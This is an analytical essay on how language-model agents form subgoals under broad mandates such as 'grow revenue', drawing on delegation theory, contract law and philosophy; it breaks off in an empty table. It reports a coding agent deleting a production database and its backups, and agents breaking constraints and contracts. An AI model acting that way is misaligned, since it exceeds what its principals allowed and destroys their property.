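# How language-model agents invent subgoals under broad mandates

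## Agents, principals and broad mandates

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so that it acts, observes the result and acts again. Its principal is the person or organisation that instructs it and on whose behalf it acts. Some instructions are narrow, such as a request to rename a file. A broad mandate names a goal or an area of work ("grow revenue", "run this research project") and leaves the agent to choose most of the intermediate objectives. A subgoal is an objective that the agent adopts while pursuing a mandate and then plans towards.

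A subgoal usually appears as a line in a plan, a to-do list or a memory file, and the agent's later actions depend on that line. Saying that an agent "adopts" a subgoal therefore requires no theory of machine minds here. Opening a spreadsheet is just a step, whereas "find out why regular customers stopped buying" is a subgoal because the agent then has to work out the steps for it.

### The loop and its parts

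There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent mostly through ordinary software, called the scaffold, which runs it in a loop and supplies its tools, memory and prompts.

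Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a small agent with the usual design. The model first reasons about the solution as a whole (plan), then writes code, which the scaffold executes (act). The code's output goes into the text the model reads before its next move (observe), and the cycle starts again. A short-term memory holds everything from the current run and empties when the run ends. The long-term memory is a file, and the agent decides what to write there.

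In the AI Village, a public project in which models from several companies work side by side on shared goals, the scaffold assembles a prompt at the start of each session. According to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the prompt describes the agent's identity, the Village and the available tools, and includes the current goal, recent chat messages and the agent's memory file. The agent takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it decides what to add to its memory. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it. Kozobarich observes that this process preserves conclusions better than the reasoning behind them. So a subgoal that an agent wrote down on Monday can appear in Tuesday's prompt alongside the principal's goal, without the doubts that originally went with it.

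Standing instructions are the text that accompanies every run, such as a system prompt or a persona file. They are separate from the mandate, and the person who types the mandate may never have read them, but they can determine what an agent sets out to do. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built explored its surroundings by listing and reading files only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. Their model was small, at about four billion parameters, and larger ones may well explore without the encouragement.

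### An agent at an online shop

Suppose the owner of a small online kitchenware shop connects an agent to the order history, the product pages, the mailbox and an advertising account, and then gives it two words: "grow revenue". In the first week the agent might adopt these subgoals:

- bring monthly revenue from 3,200 to 4,000 euros by the end of the quarter
- win back customers who have not ordered for six months
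- get more of the visitors who fill a basket to complete the order
- raise the prices of the five best-selling items
- find cafés that will buy mugs by the box
- collect more product reviews

The instruction contains only a quantity to change and the direction to change it in. The amount, the deadline, the lapsed customers and the cafés all come from somewhere else.

Closer study of the two words would not have produced the list either. A shop's revenue is the number of visitors, times the share of them who buy, times the average value of an order. If 4,000 people visit in a month, 2 per cent of them buy and the average order is 40 euros, then

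4,000 × 0.02 × 40 = 3,200 euros.

Any one of three changes would bring revenue to 4,000 euros: a quarter more visitors, a buying share of 2.5 per cent, or an average order of 50 euros. They differ in what they cost, how likely they are to work and whom they annoy, and the instruction "grow revenue" doesn't specify how to rank those factors. Another agent could have followed it just as faithfully by starting with advertisements, a German version of the site and a summer sale.

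The owner conveys more than the two words of the instruction. Owner and agent can both be expected to assume that the shop should not charge customers for goods it never sends. This is implied content, which an instruction conveys without stating it. It rules out some candidates but leaves many.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a live version of the same situation. The company put an agent running on GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in charge of a simple iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent checked the business's cash, revenue and users. It found several possible improvements to the product, but concluded that growth was a better use of its time than engineering and spent much of the day looking for a channel to promote the app. The agent decided for itself, perhaps sensibly, to put promotion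 ahead of a better product, since the prompt didn't rank the two.

Now suppose the owner had written "change the price of item 14 to 9 euros". This task is closed, because the instruction specifies both the goal and the test of success, which is whether the product page shows 9 euros. The agent must still log in and find the page, but any competent agent would do that, so the owner would learn very little about this particular agent by watching it.

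If the owner had instead written "do whatever you like", the agent would have to choose the goal as well as the means. The AI Village organisers do something close to this every few weeks, when they let the models pick individual goals. The goals Kozobarich lists range from philosophical conversations with humans to a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day.

A system at one extreme is called a task executor, and it carries out a task using a goal and success criterion that someone else sets. The other extreme is an autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". It generates its own goals, chooses among them and judges its own success.

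Workplaces have long had a similar range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it through an employee's career. The employee starts by fixing an export button reported as broken. With experience, they are given a goal without a method, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now take a goal and find the method, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. "Grow revenue" gives an agent a goal without a method, but to pursue it the agent soon has to decide what the shop should work on next, as a senior employee would.

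### From AutoGPT to runs of several days

Open mandates for language models became popular in the spring of 2023 with two hobby-scale programs, AutoGPT by Toran Bruce Richards and BabyAGI by Yohei Nakajima. The user typed a one-sentence objective and left the subgoals to the model. The program prompted the model to write tasks for itself, then fed those tasks back to it as further prompts. The sample objective in BabyAGI's original code was to solve world hunger, and the first task was to develop a task list. Both programs drew enormous attention, but neither was dependable. They tended to repeat themselves, lose track of what they were doing, or run up costs without finishing.

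Dependable agents came later, and they came through programming. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released its counterpart, Codex, in April. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's work rose nearly tenfold over roughly the same period. (Most of the authors work at OpenAI, and the task lengths are estimates.)

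Much broader mandates appeared alongside this, largely as experiments. The AI Village began in 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. It now has 27 agents running for eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. One of these goals was to reduce global poverty. On the website Running Unattended, an anonymous operator has given an AI $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000 in revenue, and lets it choose the product, the price and the customers. The AI's only memory between sessions is a set of text files. By day 2 it had written alternative plans to use if its first plan had failed by day 14. The site is the only evidence for this, but the set-up is cheap enough that there is little reason to doubt it.

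How long agents now work without anyone stepping in depends heavily on whose agents one counts. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months before, and it then fell somewhat. Those figures cover interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard, and they are getting old. Much longer runs now happen elsewhere. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the advertising company Monks, says some coding runs last 36 to 48 hours and sizable projects last several days. He is describing his own firm's work, and nobody outside the firm appears to have checked his account. A reasonable summary for late 2026 is that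 most stretches of unattended work are short, a full day is achievable, and a few organisations claim several days.

Other figures are easy to mistake for measures of how long an agent runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a human would need. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but this doesn't directly measure how long the model runs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmark figures also greatly overstate what agents manage in real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in mid-August. That figure adds up the work of many agents running in parallel, and over half of the successful tasks in the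 four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

An agent can also run for a long time without a broad mandate. Staff write the requirements for the Monks agents before the agents start building. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on his software projects with nobody watching. The sessions repair failed builds, sort through reported issues and add features he requested the night before. Holloran sets many of these objectives himself, and he reviews the results before merging them.

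Still, duration and goal content do interact. Anthropic examined why Claude Code stops of its own accord, using Claude to classify the reasons. The most common, at 35 per cent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so it can either wait until morning or settle such questions itself. A principal who wants the work done by morning has in effect asked the agent to settle them.

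### How much the agent supplies

Goal content is whatever distinguishes the objectives an agent pursues from the others it could have pursued. At the shop, it is whatever makes the difference between writing to lapsed customers and running a summer sale. Some of it comes from the owner's two words, some from implied content, and the rest, the agent's share, from the agent itself. One question about any agent under a broad mandate is how large that share is. It can't be determined from the list of six subgoals alone, because the order history may have made one subgoal obvious to anybody who looked, and a line in the standing instructions may have prompted another.

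The other question is what kind of system the agent would be if its share were large. The shop agent is not fully autotelic, because it did not choose revenue as its end. But it does more than a task executor, because it chooses what to pursue each day and may also have to decide when it has succeeded. Kozobarich found that when agents in the Village had open-ended goals and no scoreboard, they constructed their own signals of completion, often the wrong ones. If the shop agent counts 200 new reviews as a good week's work, it has set both the objective and the standard for meeting it, and the owner may find that revenue has not changed.

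## How much an instruction leaves open

An agent can only supply what its instruction leaves open. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, explained in 1999 what "open" means here, as part of a theory meant for software agents in general. They define delegation by way of the principal's plan: the principal needs or wants something from another agent, and gives that agent's action a place in the plan. (Their words for principal and agent are "client" and "contractor".)

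### Open and closed delegation

The thing delegated is a task, which Falcone and Castelfranchi write as a pair

τ = (α, g),

where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action brings about. Each brings the other along. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, even if they have no idea which. When the shop owner asks for item 14 to cost 9 euros, both parts are plain. With "grow revenue", g is a direction without an amount, and α is blank.

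Delegation ranges from closed, where the principal specifies the task completely, to open, where the principal specifies it minimally. The instruction "Get more of the visitors who fill a basket to complete the order" falls between the two because it specifies which part of revenue to work on but not how.

A task can leave open the plan for reaching the result, or whether and when to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi's example of the second kind is a command of the form "if it is the case, then do x", which leaves the agent to judge whether the case has arisen. If the owner writes "reorder mugs when we need them", reordering may take one click on a supplier's form, but the delegation is still open because "when we need them" could mean twenty mugs left or two. "Grow revenue" is open in both ways, since the agent has to work out what would raise revenue and whether to try it this month.

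Delegating a practical action without specifying how to do it also delegates some of the thinking. The agent must at least find a plan and apply it, and sometimes it must choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this the agent's discretion, and subgoals come from it. The subgoal "win back lapsed customers", for example, came from a search that the owner never mentioned. They treat checking the result as a further action, which the principal can keep, delegate to the agent or a third party, or give up. An owner who types a two-word instruction and doesn't open the accounts for a month has given up the check, probably without noticing.

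A principal may leave an instruction open for lack of time or skill, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put most weight on ignorance. Carrying out a plan often takes local, up-to-date knowledge that the principal doesn't have when giving the instruction. The owner can't tell the agent which customers to write to if she hasn't read the order history, and reading it is part of what she wants done. In their view, even the most closed task leaves a little open, because an agent has to monitor and adjust its actions as it goes. When a principal delegates part of a plan openly, there can be nobody who knows the whole plan. For example, the owner doesn't know how the agent intends to raise revenue, while the agent doesn't know that she hopes to sell the shop next year.

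The more an agent solves for itself, the less it behaves like an obedient tool and the more likely its result is to differ from what the principal expected. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that this trade-off exists but do not measure it. The difference can also be an improvement if the principal's expectation was poor, and they provide a scale for such cases.

### Five levels of help

Suppose the owner writes "email a 10 per cent discount code to everyone who hasn't ordered for six months", because she wants those customers to order again. The agent could respond at any of five levels:

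- Literal help is exactly what the principal delegated. The agent emails the code to those customers and stops.
- Overhelp goes further but leaves the principal's plan intact. The agent emails the code, then reminds anyone who hasn't used it two days before it expires.
- Critical help reaches the intended result by a different plan. The order history shows that most of these customers left when postage went up, so the agent offers them free postage instead.
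- Critical overhelp changes the plan and also goes beyond it. The agent offers free postage, and includes customers who have been quiet for four months and look likely to leave.
- Hyper-critical help serves an interest that the principal hadn't considered, at the expense of the delegated task. The agent discovers that many of these customers own mugs from a batch that cracks under boiling water. It sends no offer and writes to warn them.

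Most principals expect some initiative, so help above the literal level usually causes no conflict. When it does, Falcone and Castelfranchi give a few reasons. The agent's change may clash with another part of the principal's plan, such as a flyer that already advertises the 10 per cent code. The principal may know that the agent's idea won't work. Or the agent may have exceeded the authority its role gives it. All these conflicts are collaborative, in that the agent is trying to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out agents that pursue goals of their own.

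The scale also measures help against a fairly definite task, which a broad mandate hardly provides. An agent told to "grow revenue" has no plan to depart from, so almost anything that raises revenue counts as literal help. Hyper-critical help, at the top of the scale, is still possible. Suppose the agent drops a popular teapot because the shop loses money on every one it sells, so revenue falls and profit rises. That is hyper-critical help if the owner cared only about revenue, but it looks more like a sensible reading of the instruction if she said "grow revenue" to mean that she wanted to make money.

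### Implied content

A shop owner who tells an agent to "grow revenue" would not expect to have to add "legally, within our budget and without ruining the brand". These unstated limits differ in how much the agent can find out about them. It can look up the law. It can assume there is a spending limit, but perhaps only the owner knows the figure. What would ruin the brand depends on what the owner thinks the shop stands for, and two reasonable people could read the same product pages and disagree about that.

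Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for those they do foresee takes time and money. Some terms, such as "don't cheapen the brand", are impossible to state clearly or for a court to verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, or one of them may avoid a subject because raising it would reveal information they want to keep private. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

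Incomplete contracts still work because society supplies the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because her contract has an implied term that she can work out by asking how other people would judge the breakage and what consequences she would face. Implied terms also protect her, so she needn't finish the job if the principal locks her out. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so they can leave such terms unwritten.

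The original argument was about reward functions, the numerical scores used in training, and it predates language-model agents that run a shop from a prompt. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends it to language models, where the number of possible outputs also makes a complete specification impossible. But unlike the box-carrying robot, a language model has learned from a great deal of text about vases and what people think of those who break them.

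There is evidence that this learning helps. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) masked a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models to predict it from the remaining text. The models recovered it nearly nine times in ten. A two-word instruction has no remaining text to draw on, so the shop agent would have to use the order history, the mailbox and the product pages instead. Recovering a term is also easier than honouring it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents that negotiated contracts with each other failed to include useful contingencies and broke the contracts when convenient.

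### Studies of underspecified prompts

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions for an online shop. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty and omitted the rest, and automated checks measured how often the output met each one. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. Leaving a requirement out still reduced accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average.

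The models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, where the share rose to 70.7 per cent. It fell to 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. This is a problem for broad mandates, because much of what an owner leaves unsaid ("unless the supplier is late", "except at Christmas") is conditional. Unstated requirements were also about twice as likely as stated ones to show a large drop in accuracy when the model changed. After one update of GPT-4o, descriptions became 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support, although the prompt had not changed.

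These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess better. The list of requirements is a more lasting problem, because Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important. The list therefore includes things that many principals would never assume, such as the use of analogies, and the 41.1 per cent figure mixes implied requirements with matters of taste.

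More detailed instructions leave less open to interpretation, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes clarity of intent and clear specifications of roles and boundaries in its framework for delegating to AI agents. But models can follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it stood alone. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85 per cent and that of a smaller model, Llama 3.3, to just under 80.

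Agents that act, rather than only write, can look for information the principal left out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated requests on an iPhone. For example, "Delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup, and the agent could check for both. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, because the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents couldn't ask questions. A common failure was to act on the initial state without looking for the calendar entry or setting that would have changed the answer.

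Mistakes can do more harm on live computer systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which the user reportedly meant a coding agent to work only in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. Ji and colleagues took 69 routine operations tasks and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far the consequences of a mistake would spread. The agents ran without a person confirming each step. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. (The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the introduction counts only runs in which the agent acted, so the share of all runs may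 be lower.) Vague references to the target caused many of these errors. The agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or production system, though a careful contractor would take such signs as a reason to stop.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated the kinds of information an instruction can lack. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing, then ran five models in four scaffolds, three times each, for 20,160 runs in all. These are the averages for the complete instructions and for those with something missing, in per cent of runs:

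| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The agents mostly failed to finish without a goal, whereas without constraints they finished as often as ever but kept to all the rules in only 4.7 per cent of runs. The scoring used the original constraints even when the agent could not see them. An agent could have guessed some of these, such as leaving stored credentials alone, but a person who had not seen the arbitrary ones would not have avoided breaking them either.

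Three of the scaffolds asked for clarification in roughly a tenth of the underspecified runs, and the fourth in about a quarter. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing. This is probably because an agent without a goal gets stuck and notices the gap, while an agent that lacks a constraint can keep working.

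All of these experiments score the agent against an answer the experimenters already had. An owner who types "grow revenue" has such an answer on some points, like the spending limit, and the agent can get those wrong. She may have no view on others, like whether to approach cafés or buy advertisements. The agent then has no intended answer to infer, and whatever it chooses is its own contribution.

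### A disputed sale

Suppose the shop agent puts everything on sale at 30 per cent off and writes to the whole mailing list. Over the next month the average order falls from 40 to 28 euros, while the number of orders rises from 80 to 150. Revenue goes from 3,200 to 4,200 euros. The goods and postage for an order cost about 24 euros throughout, so what the shop keeps is

before the sale: 80 × (40 − 24) = 1,280 euros

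during the sale: 150 × (28 − 24) = 600 euros.

The plan in the agent's memory file lists revenue as the target, and revenue is up by nearly a third. The owner is appalled, because she says she obviously wanted more profit, and her shop doesn't hold sales anyway.

The owner's claim that "revenue" obviously meant profit is weaker than it feels to her. Her private intention can't settle what the instruction implied, because implied content is what both sides could be expected to assume. The literal wording can't settle it either, since by that standard the woman carrying boxes could have walked straight through the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would ask how the surrounding community judges such an act, and shopkeepers would probably disagree about giving up profit for revenue. Many accept thin margins for a while to gain customers who may come back at full price. Nearly all would condemn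 selling below cost for no reason, but this sale still made 4 euros an order.

Whether her complaint about sales is fair depends on what the agent could have found out. If the order history shows four years without a discount, and the mailbox contains a message in which she turns down a voucher site on principle, the agent could have learned that she doesn't want sales, and her complaint is fair. If the shop opened in spring and she has never mentioned the subject, no agent, human or otherwise, could have been expected to know.

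Small changes to the story can change the verdict, as with the vase. A carrier might be right to break it to deliver urgent medical equipment, but might have to spare it no matter what if it were sacred. If the shop owner had written that she needed 4,000 euros in the till by the end of the month to pay a supplier, the sale would seem sensible. If the mugs had come from a potter whose contract with the shop, in the same mailbox, forbids discounts, even 5 per cent off would have been wrong.

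## Means, specifications and added aims

The shop owner and her agent could disagree about the sale in two ways. They might disagree about whether a discount raises revenue, which the sales figures can settle. Or they might disagree about whether she wanted revenue or profit, and there the figures are no help, since both sides accept that revenue rose and profit fell. The word "subgoal" covers decisions of both sorts, and it also covers objectives that have nothing to do with what the owner asked for. It helps to have separate names:

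- A means helps to bring about the end that the mandate names. The agent emails a discount code so that lapsed customers will order again.
- A specification settles what a vague end amounts to. The agent decides that "revenue" means recurring revenue this year, so subscriptions count and one-off orders don't.
- An added aim does neither. The agent spends three days trying to win an argument with someone who criticised the shop's mugs online, although hardly any customers will see it.

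Most of the subgoals from the shop agent's first week were means. "Bring monthly revenue from 3,200 to 4,000 euros by the end of the quarter" was a specification, because it defined how much growth was enough and set a deadline. A subgoal's type depends on its role in the agent's plan, so its wording can mislead. For example, arguing with the critic would be a means if his posts were driving buyers away.

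### Deliberating about ends

The philosophical debate about means and specifications goes back to Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, he explains, takes healing as given and works backwards from it. If several means would do, he looks for the one that works most easily and best. If there is only one, he asks how to obtain it, then what that requires, and so on until he reaches something he can do now, which becomes his first step.

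The shop agent plans in much the same way. To reach 4,000 euros, it needs more orders. Lapsed customers might place them if it wrote to them, so it first opens the order history to find out who they are.

But an end can be too vague to work backwards from. If one treatment would give a patient two years in pain and another one comfortable year, the doctor has to decide what counts as helping her before he can look for the best way to do it.

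Many scholars think Aristotle allowed for this. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" is literally closer to "things toward the end", as Cammack (2013) explains in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two ideas in the phrase. One is a causal means to a settled end, such as a cloak against the cold or a drug for pain. The other is a constituent of the end, which already counts as achieving it in whole or in part. Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, gives the example of someone who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. If she chooses a concert, the concert is itself the entertainment rather than a cause of it, so her choice makes a vague end definite, as a specification does.

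Aurel Kolnai went further in a paper titled "Deliberation Is of Ends". Williams credits him with the point that discovering a causal means to an end is not in itself practical reasoning. An agent that learns that discount codes bring back lapsed customers has learned a fact about customers. Its reasoning becomes practical when it considers whether a code would be the cheapest or least annoying way to bring them back, which requires considering what else the owner cares about.

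Cammack herself thinks that Aristotle meant what he wrote. On her account, he uses "deliberation" only for practical matters within our power, and our ends are not in our power because they come from nature. We can still reason about ends, but Aristotle uses other verbs for that, such as "search for" and "define". She also objects that if "things toward the end" include decisions about what the end is, the distinction between the two disappears. This is a good reason to keep specifications separate from means. She may well be right about Aristotle, but whether the activity is deliberating or defining, someone has to do it before the shop agent can tell a good plan from a bad one.

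It is less clear how anyone can specify an end without being arbitrary. Henry Richardson's answer, in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, is that a person can judge a specification by how well it fits her other ends. Suppose the owner hopes to sell the shop next year, and buyers pay more for a business with subscribers. Recurring revenue then fits her plan to sell better than a busy summer would. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. An instrumentalist could still accept Richardson's standard, because it judges one end only by others that the person already has.

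Delegation complicates this because the agent does the specifying, but the owner's ends are the ones that matter. An agent that knows about the planned sale can interpret "revenue" to suit those ends. If it doesn't know, it may interpret the word to suit whatever it usually does for online shops. The two specifications can be equally coherent.

### Plans with gaps

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that plans are typically partial and that we fill them in as we go. Someone who decides in January to spend a week in Lisbon in May has not yet chosen a flight, so her plan gives her a problem to solve. It also rules out other options, so she turns down a conference in Oslo that week without comparing the two trips from scratch. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, summarise Bratman's view as treating past plans as "defeasibly fixed constraints on deliberation". "Defeasibly"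 means that she can reopen the decision if something important changes, such as her mother falling ill.

"Grow revenue" is also a partial plan, but the owner adopts it and the agent fills it in. Suppose the agent writes "growth means recurring revenue this year" in its memory file. A week later a supplier offers 300 cheap mugs for a summer sale, and the agent declines because a sale brings only one-off orders. The owner never ruled out a sale, but the agent's note now has the effect of an instruction. The note will keep ruling out options as long as it stays in the file, whereas a failed discount email is over in a week.

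Knowing who made a plan, and roughly why, makes it easier to reconsider sensibly. An agent's memory file tends to lose the reasoning, as Kozobarich observed, so a later session could easily mistake the line about recurring revenue for the owner's wish.

### Why specifying adds goal content

The argument that specifying an end adds goal content goes as follows:

1. Several specifications fit the mandate, and they are incompatible. In at least some situations, an agent that does well by one does badly by another.
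2. Nothing in the mandate selects one of them, either in its words or in its implied content.
3. The agent can't keep pursuing the mandate without settling on one, whether openly or through what it counts as success.
4. The specification it settles on makes a difference to which objectives it pursues.
5. So whoever settles on the specification supplies goal content.

Suppose the agent has time for one project this quarter and can forecast the results perfectly. It could run a summer sale, or it could sell a coffee subscription at 15 euros a month, which would attract 40 subscribers at once:

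| Project | Extra revenue this quarter (euros) | Recurring revenue per month afterwards (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Summer sale | 2,000 | 0 |
| Coffee subscription | 40 × 15 × 3 = 1,800 | 40 × 15 = 600 |

The sale is better if "revenue" means this quarter's takings, and the subscription is better if it means recurring revenue. The agent already knows everything relevant about the customers, so more research would not help it choose.

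When an agent chooses a means, by contrast, the end supplies the standard for a good choice. If the end is recurring revenue, the agent might sell subscriptions by email or with a card in each parcel, and the better method is the one that brings in more subscribers for the money. Finding out which method does so may take a lot of skill.

The first premise is easy to defend, because most broad mandates leave open how much is enough, by when and at what risk. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that perfectly rational people often seem content with good enough results when they know they could do better, and that they can differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose one campaign would bring in 300 euros for certain, and another has a one in four chance of bringing in 1,400 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 euros on average, but a cautious owner could sensibly prefer the 300.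 More specific wording can close some of these gaps. Bottleneck Labs' prompt to "grow this business as much as possible, now" specified the amount and the timing, but not whether growth meant users, revenue or cash.

An agent can get around the third premise for a while. It can start with projects that raise revenue on any reading, such as repairing a broken payment page. It can also combine specifications by following them in turn, with a sale in July and subscriptions from September. Williams lists this as a form of deliberation. If the agent can reach the owner, it can ask her to supply the missing content. But an agent that works alone for weeks will probably run out of projects that are good on every reading.

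Specifying an end and choosing a means are different tasks, but the contrast is also less sharp than the argument suggests, because an agent often does both at once. An agent told to increase revenue may find two means that work equally well but annoy different customers, and the goal of revenue doesn't determine which customers to spare. If the agent decides to spare the regulars, it has in effect changed the end from "revenue" to "revenue without annoying the regulars", which is a small specification made while choosing a means.

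### What the principal already wanted

Defenders of the agent could reject the second premise and argue that a good agent, like a good assistant, specifies an end by working out what the principal already wanted. On this view, the agent adds nothing, because the content comes from the principal even though she never put it into words.

Williams points out that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic may believe that a bottle contains gin when it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, even if he says he wants to. An owner who asks for revenue only because she believes it will leave her with more money is in a similar position, and an agent that aims at profit may serve her better than one that follows her instruction literally.

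The owner can also want something she has never thought about. Fehige proposes, roughly, that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully pictured it. He also suggests a comparative version, in which she pictures both it and its opposite. The owner may never have considered subscriptions, but if she would clearly be happier picturing a shop with steady subscribers than one without, then on this view she wants them, and the agent could infer that.

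The reply succeeds when the principal already has wants that select one specification and the agent's choice depends on evidence of those wants, so that different evidence would have led to a different choice. If the shop's owner has told a broker in a letter that she needs subscribers before she can sell, and the agent chooses recurring revenue because it read that letter in the shop's mailbox, the content comes from her. An agent that never opens the mailbox and chooses recurring revenue for every shop it runs supplies the content itself, even if the choice happens to match her wishes and she is just as pleased with it.

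Sometimes a person has no definite wish for an agent to infer. Williams denies that a person's motivations are a fixed stock, because deliberating can remove desires and imagination can create new ones. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, which gives a qualified defence of his view, attributes part of the indeterminacy to deliberation being guided by imagination rather than rules. The owner might choose subscriptions if she first pictures a quiet January with money coming in, and the sale if she first pictures a shop full of orders in July. An agent that describes only the subscriptions and then asks for her approval will probably get it. If she says "yes, that's what I wanted", she could be recognising an old wish or could have just acquired a new one.

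A user's preference is better evidence if she states it before she sees the agent's proposal. Even then, it may rule out some specifications and leave several others open. If she insists on revenue within the year but has no view on where it should come from, the agent supplies everything in the specification except the deadline.

### Three tests

An agent's own account of its subgoals is a reasonable place to start. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions by asking "Why?", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* retells her best-known example. A man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping water to a house to poison the people inside, and he is poisoning them to change the regime. Each "why?" leads to a wider description of what he is doing. If someone asks the shop agent why it is emailing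 lapsed customers, the answers should lead to revenue. If they then ask why it is pursuing recurring revenue, it may answer that growth consists in recurring revenue, which suggests that the subgoal is a specification of growth.

An agent can give a plausible answer for almost any subgoal. It might claim, for example, that it is arguing with the critic to protect the brand. Testing its behavior is more reliable than relying on its answers. The owner can copy the agent's files, change one thing and watch what the copy does next. She should repeat each test several times, since the same agent may act differently on another run.

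The withdrawal test is to cancel the mandate and see whether the agent drops the subgoal. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a widely discussed view that rationality requires people to make their means and ends cohere, either by taking the means or by giving up the end. When the owner withdraws the end, the agent no longer has a reason for the discount email or a use for a definition of revenue. If the agent keeps arguing with a critic after the mandate is cancelled, the argument is probably an added aim.

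For the satisfaction test, the owner tells the agent that it has already achieved the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cook who has finished making a salad but obsessively keeps chopping nuts, though the chopping is no longer a step towards anything. The test gives an odd result for a specification, because "you have already grown revenue enough" makes no sense until somebody has said how much is enough. If the owner can't describe the mandate as achieved without mentioning the subgoal, the subgoal is a specification.

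The substitution test checks whether an agent switches when it learns of a better way to reach its goal. Aristotle's doctor would switch, since he wants whatever produces health most easily and best. An agent that treats the discount email as a means should likewise abandon it if free postage would bring back the same customers for less. But if the agent turns down a cheap way to raise one-off sales because those sales would not recur, it is using recurring revenue as a specification, by which it judges the possible means.

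These are the results to expect:

| Subgoal | The owner withdraws the mandate | The agent has already achieved the end | A cheaper route appears |
|---|---|---|---|
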